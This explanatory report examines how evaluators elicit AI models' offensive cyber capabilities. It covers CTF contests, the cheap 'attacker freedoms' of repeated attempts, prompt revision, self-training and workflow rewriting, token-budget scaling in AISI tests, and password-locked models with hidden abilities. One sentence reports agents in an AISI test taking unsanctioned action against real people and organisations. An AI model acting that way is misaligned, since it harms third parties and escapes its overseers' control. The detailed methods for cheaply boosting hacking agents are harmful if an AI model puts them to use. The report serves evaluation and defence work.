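Contest leaderboards also omit information that evaluators need, such as the failed setups, the amount spent on each model, and how much a person helped. Palisade described the agents in AI vs. Humans as fully autonomous, but CAI's developers mention minimal human supervision. Such supervision matters if the result is meant to show what the model does alone, but not if the threat actor is a person using AI, who could supervise it too.

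Evaluators can instead buy the setups themselves. In late 2024, AISI ran a bounty programme that paid for new evaluations and offered to license scaffolds that improved agents' performance. Evaluators can run a licensed scaffold on the next model and control the budget and number of attempts. A contest compares more entrants with human teams, but it may leave the organisers with little more than a ranking.

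### Harder contests and more entrants

The success at AI vs. Humans did not extend to the most difficult events. In April 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in PlaidCTF and the qualifying round for the DEF CON CTF, two of the world's hardest contests, and it solved no challenges in either. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none. By November, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had finished 25th in one of the year's hardest events, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. This result shows that Claude's zero scores did not mark a lasting limit on AI. It does not prove that Anthropic had under-elicited Claude, because both the model and the scaffold had changed.

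The number of AI teams also grew quickly, from a handful in March to 120 active teams at Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025. CAI won the AI side with 41 of 45 flags. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025) describes a one-person entry that came fifth with 38 flags. 0ca has also published the agent's attempts, which is roughly what a bounty organiser would want, since other people can learn from the failures. 0ca did not solve any challenges but encouraged the agents to try new approaches when they gave up, which may itself be a useful form of elicitation.

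Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares these AI teams, which worked with human oversight, with 958 human-only teams on the same tasks. Averaged over the challenges, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams, but only 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box sells training, so it may have a commercial interest in the result. The teams also chose whether to use AI, so the ratios don't measure how much AI would help a given team.

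In 2026 it became harder to tell human and AI results apart. At Hack The Box's annual contest for company security teams, 17 of the top 25 teams had an AI agent, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Yet agents submitted only 4.2% of the flags. Woollacott (2026), in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box*, quotes Hack The Box's caution that the data do not show that AI made these teams better. Good teams may adopt new tools sooner.

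Some organisers have responded by separating players who use AI agents from those who don't. HFCTF, a Canadian contest, gave each group its own scoreboard, and twice as many people signed up for the one without agents. *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026) supports keeping the split but describes the burden of policing it. Two sets of challenges also contained traps for AI agents. An agent that failed there might have a weakness that real defenders could exploit, or it might only have fallen for a trick specific to the contest.

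Among the recent competitions, a university event with 17 new challenges was the most informative about elicitation. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran four scaffolds with each of three Claude models on the same tasks, a comparison that could not be made from the 2025 leaderboards. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points for $96 in model fees, enough for second place among the human teams. With the strong models, results varied sharply between scaffolds, and scaffolds with restricted or fixed tools tended to stop improving early. The weaker models did about equally badly with every scaffold.

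This complicates the lesson of InterCode-CTF, because a comparison of scaffolds on a weak model may find no difference and lead evaluators to choose the simplest, which could then limit the next model's performance. Tang and colleagues also found that people using an AI assistant often limited its performance by giving it poor instructions or too little context. The autonomous agents avoided this problem and beat most of the human teams. Recruiting more inexperienced users therefore doesn't replace having a few people who know how to build agents.

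Simple agents have also done less well outside contests. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* tested several agents and ten human professionals on real systems. ARTEMIS, a purpose-built scaffold that creates and directs its own sub-agents, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall. Existing scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals. An off-the-shelf coding agent had done as well as anything else in AI vs. Humans, but an evaluator who used only such agents in this test would have placed AI well below the typical professional.

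## Five attacker freedoms on a small compute budget

In these competitions, people did most of the work of improving the agents, but an attacker could leave much of it to the model. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, tested how much an open-weight model could improve its own hacking with 8 GPU-hours of compute (for example, one chip for eight hours or four chips for two). The compute, on Nvidia's H100, a chip used to train and run AI models, cost less than $36.

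The attacker in this study gets no help from experts or from a stronger model, so that any gain reflects the risk from the model itself. The exclusion is not complete, because the researchers wrote the model's instructions for revising its prompts and scaffold. They also considered the law. Wei, the lead author, points out in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that US negligence law considers whether a risk was foreseeable, and a dangerous modification that costs $36 is easier to foresee than one that costs millions.

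### The five freedoms

Wei and colleagues gave the attacker five ways to improve an agent:

- More attempts: the agent starts the task again from scratch until it succeeds or the budget runs out.
- More turns: the agent can take more actions within one attempt.
- Revised prompts: after a failure, the model reads the record of the attempt and adds advice to the task description for the next one.
- Self-training: the attacker fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
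- Revised workflow: the model rewrites the part of the scaffold that organises its planning and tool use, and the attacker keeps the version that scores best on practice tasks.

More attempts, more turns and revised prompts use compute during the attack, mostly to solve one task. Self-training and workflow revision use compute before the attack, and any improvement may carry over to many targets.

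Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations and found that none used revised prompts, self-training or revised workflows. Several allowed repeated attempts, with up to 30 in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Targets that can be reset

This kind of search relies on a clear signal of success, which hackers usually get. Software can run many attempts and pick out the successful one without a person reading them all. Someone using a model to write persuasive articles has no such quick test. Hacking can also pay well enough to cover the cost of many failures. Wei puts ransomware income at over $1 billion a year.

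The attacker also needs to be able to restart from the same state, which is possible with a file on their own computer but not with a login page that locks accounts. Wei and colleagues call resettable environments "non-stateful" and non-resettable ones "stateful".

All five freedoms are available in a resettable environment. A non-resettable environment allows only one attempt, which rules out repetition and prompt revision. More turns may still help, but the agent can't undo a bad move, so most of the improvement has to come from preparation.

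An attacker can partly get around this by studying the target and practising on a copy. If they don't care which company they break into, they might also attack many, treating each as a fresh attempt. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), agents that learn by trial and error suit attackers who can rehearse on a similar network, while agents that adapt quickly suit those who expect many similar victims and little time in each. Defenders can also make resetting harder by responding while the attacker is still working, as the AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) do, so the target can change even within one attempt.

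### What eight GPU-hours bought

Wei and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from 2024, in an existing scaffold from New York University (NYU), after removing the tool that let the model give up. They tested repeated attempts and extra turns on three CTF benchmarks: InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF (200 university-level tasks), and Cybench (40 tasks from professional competitions). They compared all five freedoms on InterCode-CTF only, with 54 tasks for practice and 36 held back for testing.

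The agent began with an average success rate of 58% on the test tasks, with 20 turns and one attempt. The reported gain of "more than 40%" is relative to that rate, so the agent's success rate rose to at least 81%, a gain of about 23 percentage points.

The paper plots most of its scores as curves, but its failure analysis also gives the average number of test tasks left unsolved.

| Change | Unsolved before (of 36) | Unsolved after | Success rate |
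|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, same prompt | 15.1 | 7.0 | 58% → 81% |
| 10 attempts, revised prompts | 16.2 | 6.7 | 55% → 81% |
| 30 turns, not 20 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 55% → 58% |
| Self-training, 5 passes over the data | 16.2 | 16.8 | 55% → 53% |
| Revised workflow, 2 rounds | 16.2 | 13.2 | 55% → 63% |

Repetition and prompt revision account for nearly all of the large gains, and both require a target that can be reset. The best result in the table for an attacker with a single attempt is an improvement of about 8 percentage points.

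Wei and colleagues concluded that prompt revision was the most dangerous freedom and that it searched more efficiently than plain repetition. In these counts, prompt revision leads repetition from the second attempt to the tenth, but always by less than one task, and the lead after ten attempts is 0.3 tasks. The two starting figures, 15.1 and 16.2, differ by more than that, although both are for the same unmodified agent.

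Revised attempts also cost more. By the researchers' estimate, 8 GPU-hours pay for 33 plain attempts but only 15 with revised prompts. To compare them on cost, one needs to know how quickly the returns to repetition diminish. The second plain attempt solves 3.6 more tasks on average, and the tenth only 0.3. Wei and colleagues note that an exponential power law often describes such curves. Fitted to the first and tenth attempts, it gives

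pass@k ≈ exp(−0.54 × k^(−0.40)).

This predicts 75% after five attempts, which matches the published count, and about 87% after 33, so plain repetition might do at least as well as prompt revision for the same money. Extrapolating from 10 attempts to 33 is risky, though, because this agent may be unable to solve the remaining tasks however often it tries.

Extra turns stopped helping at 40. In one run with a limit of 60, the agent began repeating itself on the fifth turn and continued until the limit.

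The evidence on self-training conflicts. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on just 33 successful attempts. Their curves show it beating the original on the test tasks after five passes over the data, but their failure counts show slightly more unsolved tasks. After ten passes, the agent got stuck repeating itself on twice as many tasks, and its attempts became more alike, which made repeated attempts less useful. Self-training also used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, leaving enough for at most three more attempts at each task.

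Revising the agent's workflow eliminated badly formatted replies, but more attempts then ran out of turns. Extra turns might have helped the revised agent more than the original, which is a reason to test the freedoms together.

### How far the result carries

The tasks in this comparison were easy, and scores on harder benchmarks improved much less. Going from 10 turns to 30 raised the average number of solved tasks from 5.1 to 6.8 out of 200 on NYU CTF, and from 2.0 to 2.5 out of 40 on Cybench. Wei and colleagues found that repeated attempts also helped on these benchmarks, but they did not test all five freedoms there with a budget of 8 GPU-hours.

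Even on InterCode-CTF, the published 95% intervals cover only part of the uncertainty, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the runs of each task while keeping the same 36 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the choice of tasks alone gives a score of 81% a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. The researchers also picked the best result for each freedom on the test tasks, which tends to exaggerate the gains.

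It takes many runs to confirm a small difference between setups. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested coding agents on a data-analysis task, with 52 runs of each combination of agent and model. Comparisons based on three runs favoured the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time. The task was not hacking, but the finding is a good reason not to rank the freedoms by differences of a fraction of a task.

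The model is also long out of date. The best scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. And $36 is a tiny budget for a criminal group. By December 2026, a similar sum bought far more. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, says that AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route for the attacker. Two OpenAI models beat it. The newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts at a model cost of about $50, according to 정 (2026), in *오픈AI 최신 모델, 홀로 가상 기업망 뚫었다...비용은 단돈 50달러*. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and nobody was defending the network.

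Wei and colleagues therefore offer a lower bound on what an attacker with a small compute budget could gain from one small model. They recommend increasing attempts and turns until the score stops rising, and publishing evidence that it has. Such evidence would expose tests that stopped too early, but not a misleading plateau like the one GPT-4 Turbo reached with Meta's prompt.

### What more money buys

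In 2026, researchers began reporting scores at several levels of spending. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) ran agents on 39 Cybench challenges with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then recalculated the scores as if each attempt had stopped at $0.80.

| Model | Score at $0.80 | Score at $2.10 | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0.0 to 6.0) |
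| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) |

An evaluator who stopped at $0.80 would have badly underestimated Claude Opus 4.8 but barely underestimated GPT-5.5. Using the same budget for every model can therefore leave elicitation gaps of very different sizes.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested agents on defensive work, investigating records of past attacks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. They concluded that spending helps attackers more than defenders. But the defensive questions were old and public, and GPT-5.5 scored 55% on them without seeing any of the records, so the test may be a poor measure of how budgets affect real investigations.

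Larger tests also found gains from higher budgets. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find a flaw in real open-source software, trigger it and write a working fix. With 90 minutes per task, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 11.0% of 615 tasks at $5, 19.2% at $10 and 34.1% with no limit on cost. At $10 it scored below GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, largely because it was expensive and more than half of its runs hit the limit. Shi and colleagues describe diminishing returns to time, but without the cost limit, Opus gained more in the last 30 minutes than in the 30 before, so its score had not levelled off when the test ended.

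More money helps much less when the agent doesn't know where to look. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested agents on business-logic flaws, where software runs as written but allows something its owner would forbid. When the researchers raised the limits on ten tasks, seven remained unsolved by any agent, and only three of the eight successes on the other three tasks needed the extra budget. GPT-5.6 Sol spent $13.18 and 238 turns on one application without proposing any flaws. Such flaws need not crash anything, so the agent probably gets few signs that it is getting closer.

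### Better search in 2026

Later experiments support the idea behind prompt revision, that an agent can learn from failed attempts. Shi and colleagues gave agents a second attempt at the tasks they had failed, with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of why it failed. Claude Opus 4.5's overall score rose from 34.1% to 41.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 10.6% to 15.4%. They attribute the gains to the feedback, arguing that a second attempt without it usually fails too, but they don't report a score for plain retries. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a plain second attempt solved nearly a quarter of the tasks the first missed.

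Changing the workflow can improve results more than increasing the budget. In *AgentXploit* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents, OpenAI's Codex scored 38.4%, and 45.8% with four times as many tokens. The purpose-built AgentXploit scaffold scored 59.3%, compared with 46.3% for Codex under the same token limit.

*DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with three scaffolds on Cybench, allowing eight hours per task. A simple ReAct agent solved 33 of 40 tasks, a general coding agent 35, and the paper's own scaffold 39. On 40 web vulnerabilities that the agent first had to locate, the same three scaffolds solved 20, 26 and 39.

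These gains don't meet Wei and colleagues' condition of no outside help, because human experts supplied knowledge for each stage of the attack. In a separate test with GLM-5.3, the full scaffold solved 30 of 40 tasks. It solved 24 without the expert knowledge and 18 without parallel exploration, in which up to three agents pursue different approaches at once. Wang and colleagues report all these results as pass@1, but one run contains several lines of search, so their score is not comparable to one attempt by a single agent.

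Training has given mixed results. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) found that fine-tuning on high-quality examples improved small open-weight models on all three benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found no significant gain from hacking-specific training of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which had already been trained extensively as a general agent. An attacker may gain less from fine-tuning a model whose developer has already done most of that training.

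### Comparing agents by cost

Cost-per-success figures can mislead in several ways. Wang and colleagues estimate that their scaffold with GLM-5.2 produces 18.94 working attacks per $1,000, compared with 4.19 for GPT-5.5 with Codex. They used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known vulnerabilities, but ran only 225 tasks, which their own experts selected. They call the estimate conservative because it counts the remaining tasks as failures. But it also assumes that those tasks would have cost no more to attempt than the selected ones, which may be wrong if the experts left out the harder ones.

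Many attackers would also not care which vulnerability let them in. *ExploitGym* (2026) requires the agent to use the intended one, so 31 of the 110 flags that GLM-5.2 captured did not count. The full 110 is the more relevant number for bounding what those attackers could do.

Kassianik and colleagues report a cost of $1.16 per solved challenge for GPT-5.5, but they seem to have divided the cost of three runs of the benchmark by the number of challenges solved in one. If DeepSeek v4 Pro's total of $64.58 covered only one run, the model would have averaged about $1.66 per challenge, more than twice its $0.75 limit. The true figure for GPT-5.5 is probably about $0.39.

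By the same measure, GPT-5.6 Sol looked cheapest, at $0.42 per solved challenge, because it refused 106 of 117 attempts and so spent almost nothing. It scored 9.4% in that run and 87.2% after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account. Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the two runs, but the refusals alone show that the first score did not reflect what the model could do. An attacker who could get a verified account, or use someone else's, might gain more from it than from any of the five freedoms.

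## Token budgets in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests

Evaluators have to end an agent's test at some point, and they usually set a limit they can afford. Until late 2025 the exact limit seemed to matter little. Most models lost track of their earlier work, failed to recover from mistakes and planned badly over long stretches, so they stopped making progress early in a run and a larger token budget rarely raised their scores.

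AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this pattern began to break down with models released in November 2025. AISI published the study in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

### Budgets of 50 million tokens

AISI and Irregular each ran a subset of their own private cyber tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times the cap it used for its published time horizons. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The scaffolds summarised earlier work as they went to make such long runs possible.

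Both older and newer models scored higher with more tokens, but the newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained little. The newer models could productively use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If p(B) is the success rate with a budget of B tokens, then

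p(B) ≈ a + b log₂ B,

so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, b. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. On the same line, going from 30% to 60% would take another 5.6 doublings and a budget of about 2.4 billion tokens. The line can't continue forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, and nobody has checked it that far out. But while it holds, an evaluator who stops at an affordable budget always leaves something unmeasured, and an attacker pays more for each further point.

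Individual runs cost little at the budgets tested. An AISI run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on most hard ones, though a few of the hardest approached $100. Evaluators spend more because they repeat runs across many tasks. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 for one model, while an attacker interested in a single target pays only for runs on that target.

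AISI could not determine exactly how much the models and the scaffolds each contributed. But models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used a long budget, which suggests that much of the change came from the models. The samples were large enough to show that scores rise with budget, but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely, so the curves might shift with more runs.

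### Cost per success

A success rate doesn't measure what an attack would cost. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeeded. METR describes an almost identical measure called cost-of-pass, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success. This is the average amount someone would pay if they made independent attempts until one worked.

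Cost per success depends on where each attempt stops. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at one task, and every success comes just before one of three spending limits.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| $10 | 20 | $984 | $49 |
| $40 | 25 | $3,384 | $135 |

Nearly all the money goes on attempts that end too early under the lowest limit. The highest limit adds $30 of spending to each of the 80 attempts that have not succeeded by $10, and only five of them then succeed, at an extra cost of $480 per success. An attacker who can restart would therefore abandon each unsuccessful attempt at $10. In general, an attempt is worth continuing only while the next dollar is more likely to produce a success there than in a new attempt.

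AISI and Irregular found this fall and rise in cost per success on difficult challenges in their own tests. AISI suggests that evaluators look for the budget where cost per success is lowest, so that they can measure capability without overspending. This is a sensible way to estimate the cost of an attack, but a poor way to set the budget for an upper bound on capability. In the example, that budget misses a fifth of the successes. In a suite of tasks, it could miss every success on tasks that agents solve only late in a run. An attacker who gets one try at a valuable target cares about the chance of success, not the average cost, and would let the agent keep working.

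### Seven benchmarks, with and without feedback

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues examined whether larger token budgets help outside cybersecurity. They tested three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks and for five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range.

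Each of the six models attempted every task five times under each of two conditions. In the first, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct answer. In the second, it received only confirmation that each answer had been received. The agent could submit up to 999 answers in either condition, but a second model ended the run if three or more consecutive answers were essentially the same.

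The table shows how much the average score rose between the highest token limit that evaluators typically use and the limit in this study. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in the limit, calculated by dividing the total gain by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two limits.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Tested limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
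|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

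Scores on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro both rose very little, but for different reasons. TerminalBench's token limit rose by only 37%, and the score was still climbing fast for such a small increase. SWE-Bench Pro's limit nearly doubled, with almost no effect on the score. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because the study used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

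McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as having levelled off if the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points, equivalent to less than one point per tenfold increase. None of the ten models had levelled off on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and none of the six had on TerminalBench. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving. The other benchmarks had no such clear pattern.

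Feedback on whether an answer was correct made a large difference on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 16.0 and 12.7. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether the agent eventually succeeded.

Attackers usually get correctness feedback, because they can tell whether a break-in has worked. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic for tasks where running code can show whether an answer is right, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. However, real attackers may not know whether a defender has noticed them, or whether the data they have copied is genuine. The agents in AISI's cyber tests learnt whether they had completed the task, but got no signal that they were getting closer.

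Larger budgets also changed the comparison between old and new models. On the capture-the-flag tasks, newer models solved more of the hard tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens on the ones they solved. Across the benchmarks, the first two improvements appeared more consistently than the reduction in token use. An evaluator who keeps the budget small may therefore miss much of the difference between model generations.

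Readers often cannot tell whether this has happened. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 descriptions of how developers and others had run the five main benchmarks, and found that 69% did not state a token limit, 77% did not state a time limit and 93% did not state a cost limit. They recommend publishing the whole curve, partly because the low end is informative about attackers with little money and the high end about well-funded ones. To use the curve for an upper bound, evaluators need to know where the threat actor would fall on it.

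### Time horizons at two budgets

In July, AISI compared the length of a task, in skilled human time, with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. In both sets, the tokens needed rose with human time approximately as a power law,

N(h) ≈ c h^α,

where h is the time a person needs, c is a constant and α is between about 0.7 and 1.0.

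A cap of B tokens then rules out every task for which N(h) > B, that is, every task longer than (B/c)^(1/α). Real tasks scatter widely around the line, so the cutoff is less sharp in practice, but the cap always biases the results against longer tasks. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model can't do long tasks, when the cap had stopped it from finishing them.

AISI estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The horizon of one somewhat weaker model rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Under the power law, this 20-fold increase in tokens would have lengthened the horizons 20- to 72-fold if the cap had been the only obstacle, but they grew six- or sevenfold. So the 2.5 million cap was a serious constraint, but the models also failed long tasks for other reasons.

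AISI has six tasks that it expects to take an expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the smaller token cap, and all six on every attempt with no cap.

The 14-hour estimate is much less reliable than the 2-hour one because it exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours. In May, AISI had said that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. The July estimate uses a statistical method that limits extreme results, which makes the calculation possible, but the suite still lacks longer tasks. It is safer to conclude only that the horizon is several times longer at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

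The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. In February, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 with the 2.5-million-token cap. For models released in the year to July, AISI found the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. Applying that increase to the earlier estimate would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months, although the two figures cover different periods. The best model's proportional gain from the larger budget was only slightly greater than the 40-minute model's, so most of the steepening must come from still weaker models that gained less.

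The same qualification applies to other published horizons. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which estimated 50% horizons of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of 2 million tokens per task. Given AISI's evidence, a larger budget would probably have produced longer horizons.

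A small token cap doesn't distort every comparison, though. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks when the limit was 2.5 million tokens. GLM-5.2 still matched Opus 4.6 when AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and more tasks.

### The Last Ones

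The Last Ones is a single long attack on a simulated company network, so the effect of the token budget is easier to follow there than in an average over many tasks. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without login details and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database.

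AISI reported that no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million tokens. This is a minimum of about 1.5 million tokens for each of the 20 hours an expert would need. A test with the 2.5-million-token cap, or even a 10-million-token cap, would have recorded no completed attacks.

AISI set the limit at 100 million tokens. These are the published results at that limit.

| Model | Runs that completed the range | Average steps (of 32) |
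|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The last row comes from CAISI (2026). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with AISI in July. By then, four closed models had completed the range, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The best two of the four completed it in 6 and 7 of 10 runs.

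Ten runs are too few to rank models that are close together. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. The Decoder reported 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5 and AISI later reported 3, but the difference has no practical meaning. Kimi K3's single success matters more than its low rate, because it sets a lower bound on the capabilities of a model whose developer planned to release the weights. Anyone with the weights could make as many attempts as they could pay for.

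In July, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at the developer's advertised prices. AISI puts the same run at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that cost $85 a run and completed the range three times in ten would cost at most $283 per success. Neither Opus model completed it that often, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model with the lowest price per run was not the cheapest way to complete an attack.

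Evaluators also have to supervise these runs, a burden that became more obvious after agents in an AISI cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026.

The Last Ones has since become too easy for the strongest models, which have also solved the harder Zero Energy range, though AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed there on every attempt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the $50 cost is for the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The $50 figure is therefore closer to a best case than to an average.

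### What a plateau shows

A score can stay flat even when a model has not reached its limit. On The Last Ones, the number of completed attacks stayed at zero up to 30 million tokens, although the agents were still getting through more of the steps as the budget grew.

HealthBench is the best evidence that extra tokens can be useless, although the agents did not use their 10 million tokens. Nearly every run ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when feedback is weak or absent. Medical advice offers no such check.

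The plateau also disappeared when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total token budget across ten shorter attempts instead of one long one. The long attempt reached their pass mark on 50% of questions, while at least one of the ten shorter attempts reached it on 78%. A patient could benefit from this only by knowing which of the ten answers was best, which an attacker whose attempts either work or fail usually would know. So even where a longer run doesn't improve the score, the same budget may achieve more when split across several attempts.

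The evidence from software engineering is mixed. AISI acknowledges that METR's results suggest scores may not keep rising at high budgets on all software tasks, and the tiny gain on SWE-Bench Pro supports this. But evaluators already give SWE-Bench Pro agents up to 16 million tokens. Across that benchmark and TerminalBench, AISI found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On MirrorCode, where agents rebuild an existing program from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not. Perhaps software scores level off once the budget is large enough for the work, and longer projects need a larger budget to reach that point.

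Some plateaus are caused by the test rather than by the limits of the model's ability. A limit on turns or time can stop an agent that still has tokens left. A score may also level off because it is already near the maximum. On The Last Ones, the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low one. McFadyen and colleagues think that only Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability.

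GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. The distinction matters for an upper bound because a better scaffold might help with planning, and a person could take over for one difficult step. AISI did not try to optimise its setup for the open-weight models and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly.

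METR also warns that score curves taken from one long run may understate what an agent could do with a small budget. Researchers can build these curves by recording how far the agent has got at each point in the run, but an agent that knew it had only 2 million tokens might plan differently from one that expected 50 million. METR says it is unclear how large this effect is.

If performance has stayed flat over several doublings of the token budget, and the agents were using the extra tokens, an attacker who can only pay for longer runs probably has little to gain. An attacker who can change the scaffold might still gain, as GPT-4 Turbo's flat scores with Meta's prompt showed in 2024.

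AISI is now trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve levels off as the token budget grows. It also wants to predict high-budget scores from lower-budget runs. This will be hardest for tasks like The Last Ones, which agents never complete in low-budget runs, so evaluators have to extrapolate from the steps the agents did complete.

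## Testing elicitation on models with a known hidden ability

Evaluators can't normally measure the elicitation gap, because nobody knows the best a model can do. Some researchers get around this by hiding an ability in a model themselves. They train the model to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to perform like a much weaker model when it doesn't. Then they try to recover the good performance without the password. Since they know how well the model does with the password, they can measure how much of that performance their methods failed to recover.

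Let w be the score of such a password-locked model without the password, p its score with the password, and e its score after elicitation. The share of the hidden ability that the researchers have recovered is

(e − w) / (p − w).

If the model scores 30% without the password and 70% with it, a technique that raises the score to 60% has recovered three-quarters of the hidden ability.

### Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations

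*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. Most of the models it tested had about 7 billion parameters, and all are long out of date. The researchers hid the models' ability to write code, solve maths problems, explain the mistake in a piece of code, and answer multiple-choice questions. They also used a fifth, artificial task, in which much smaller models applied a series of simple functions to a few digits.

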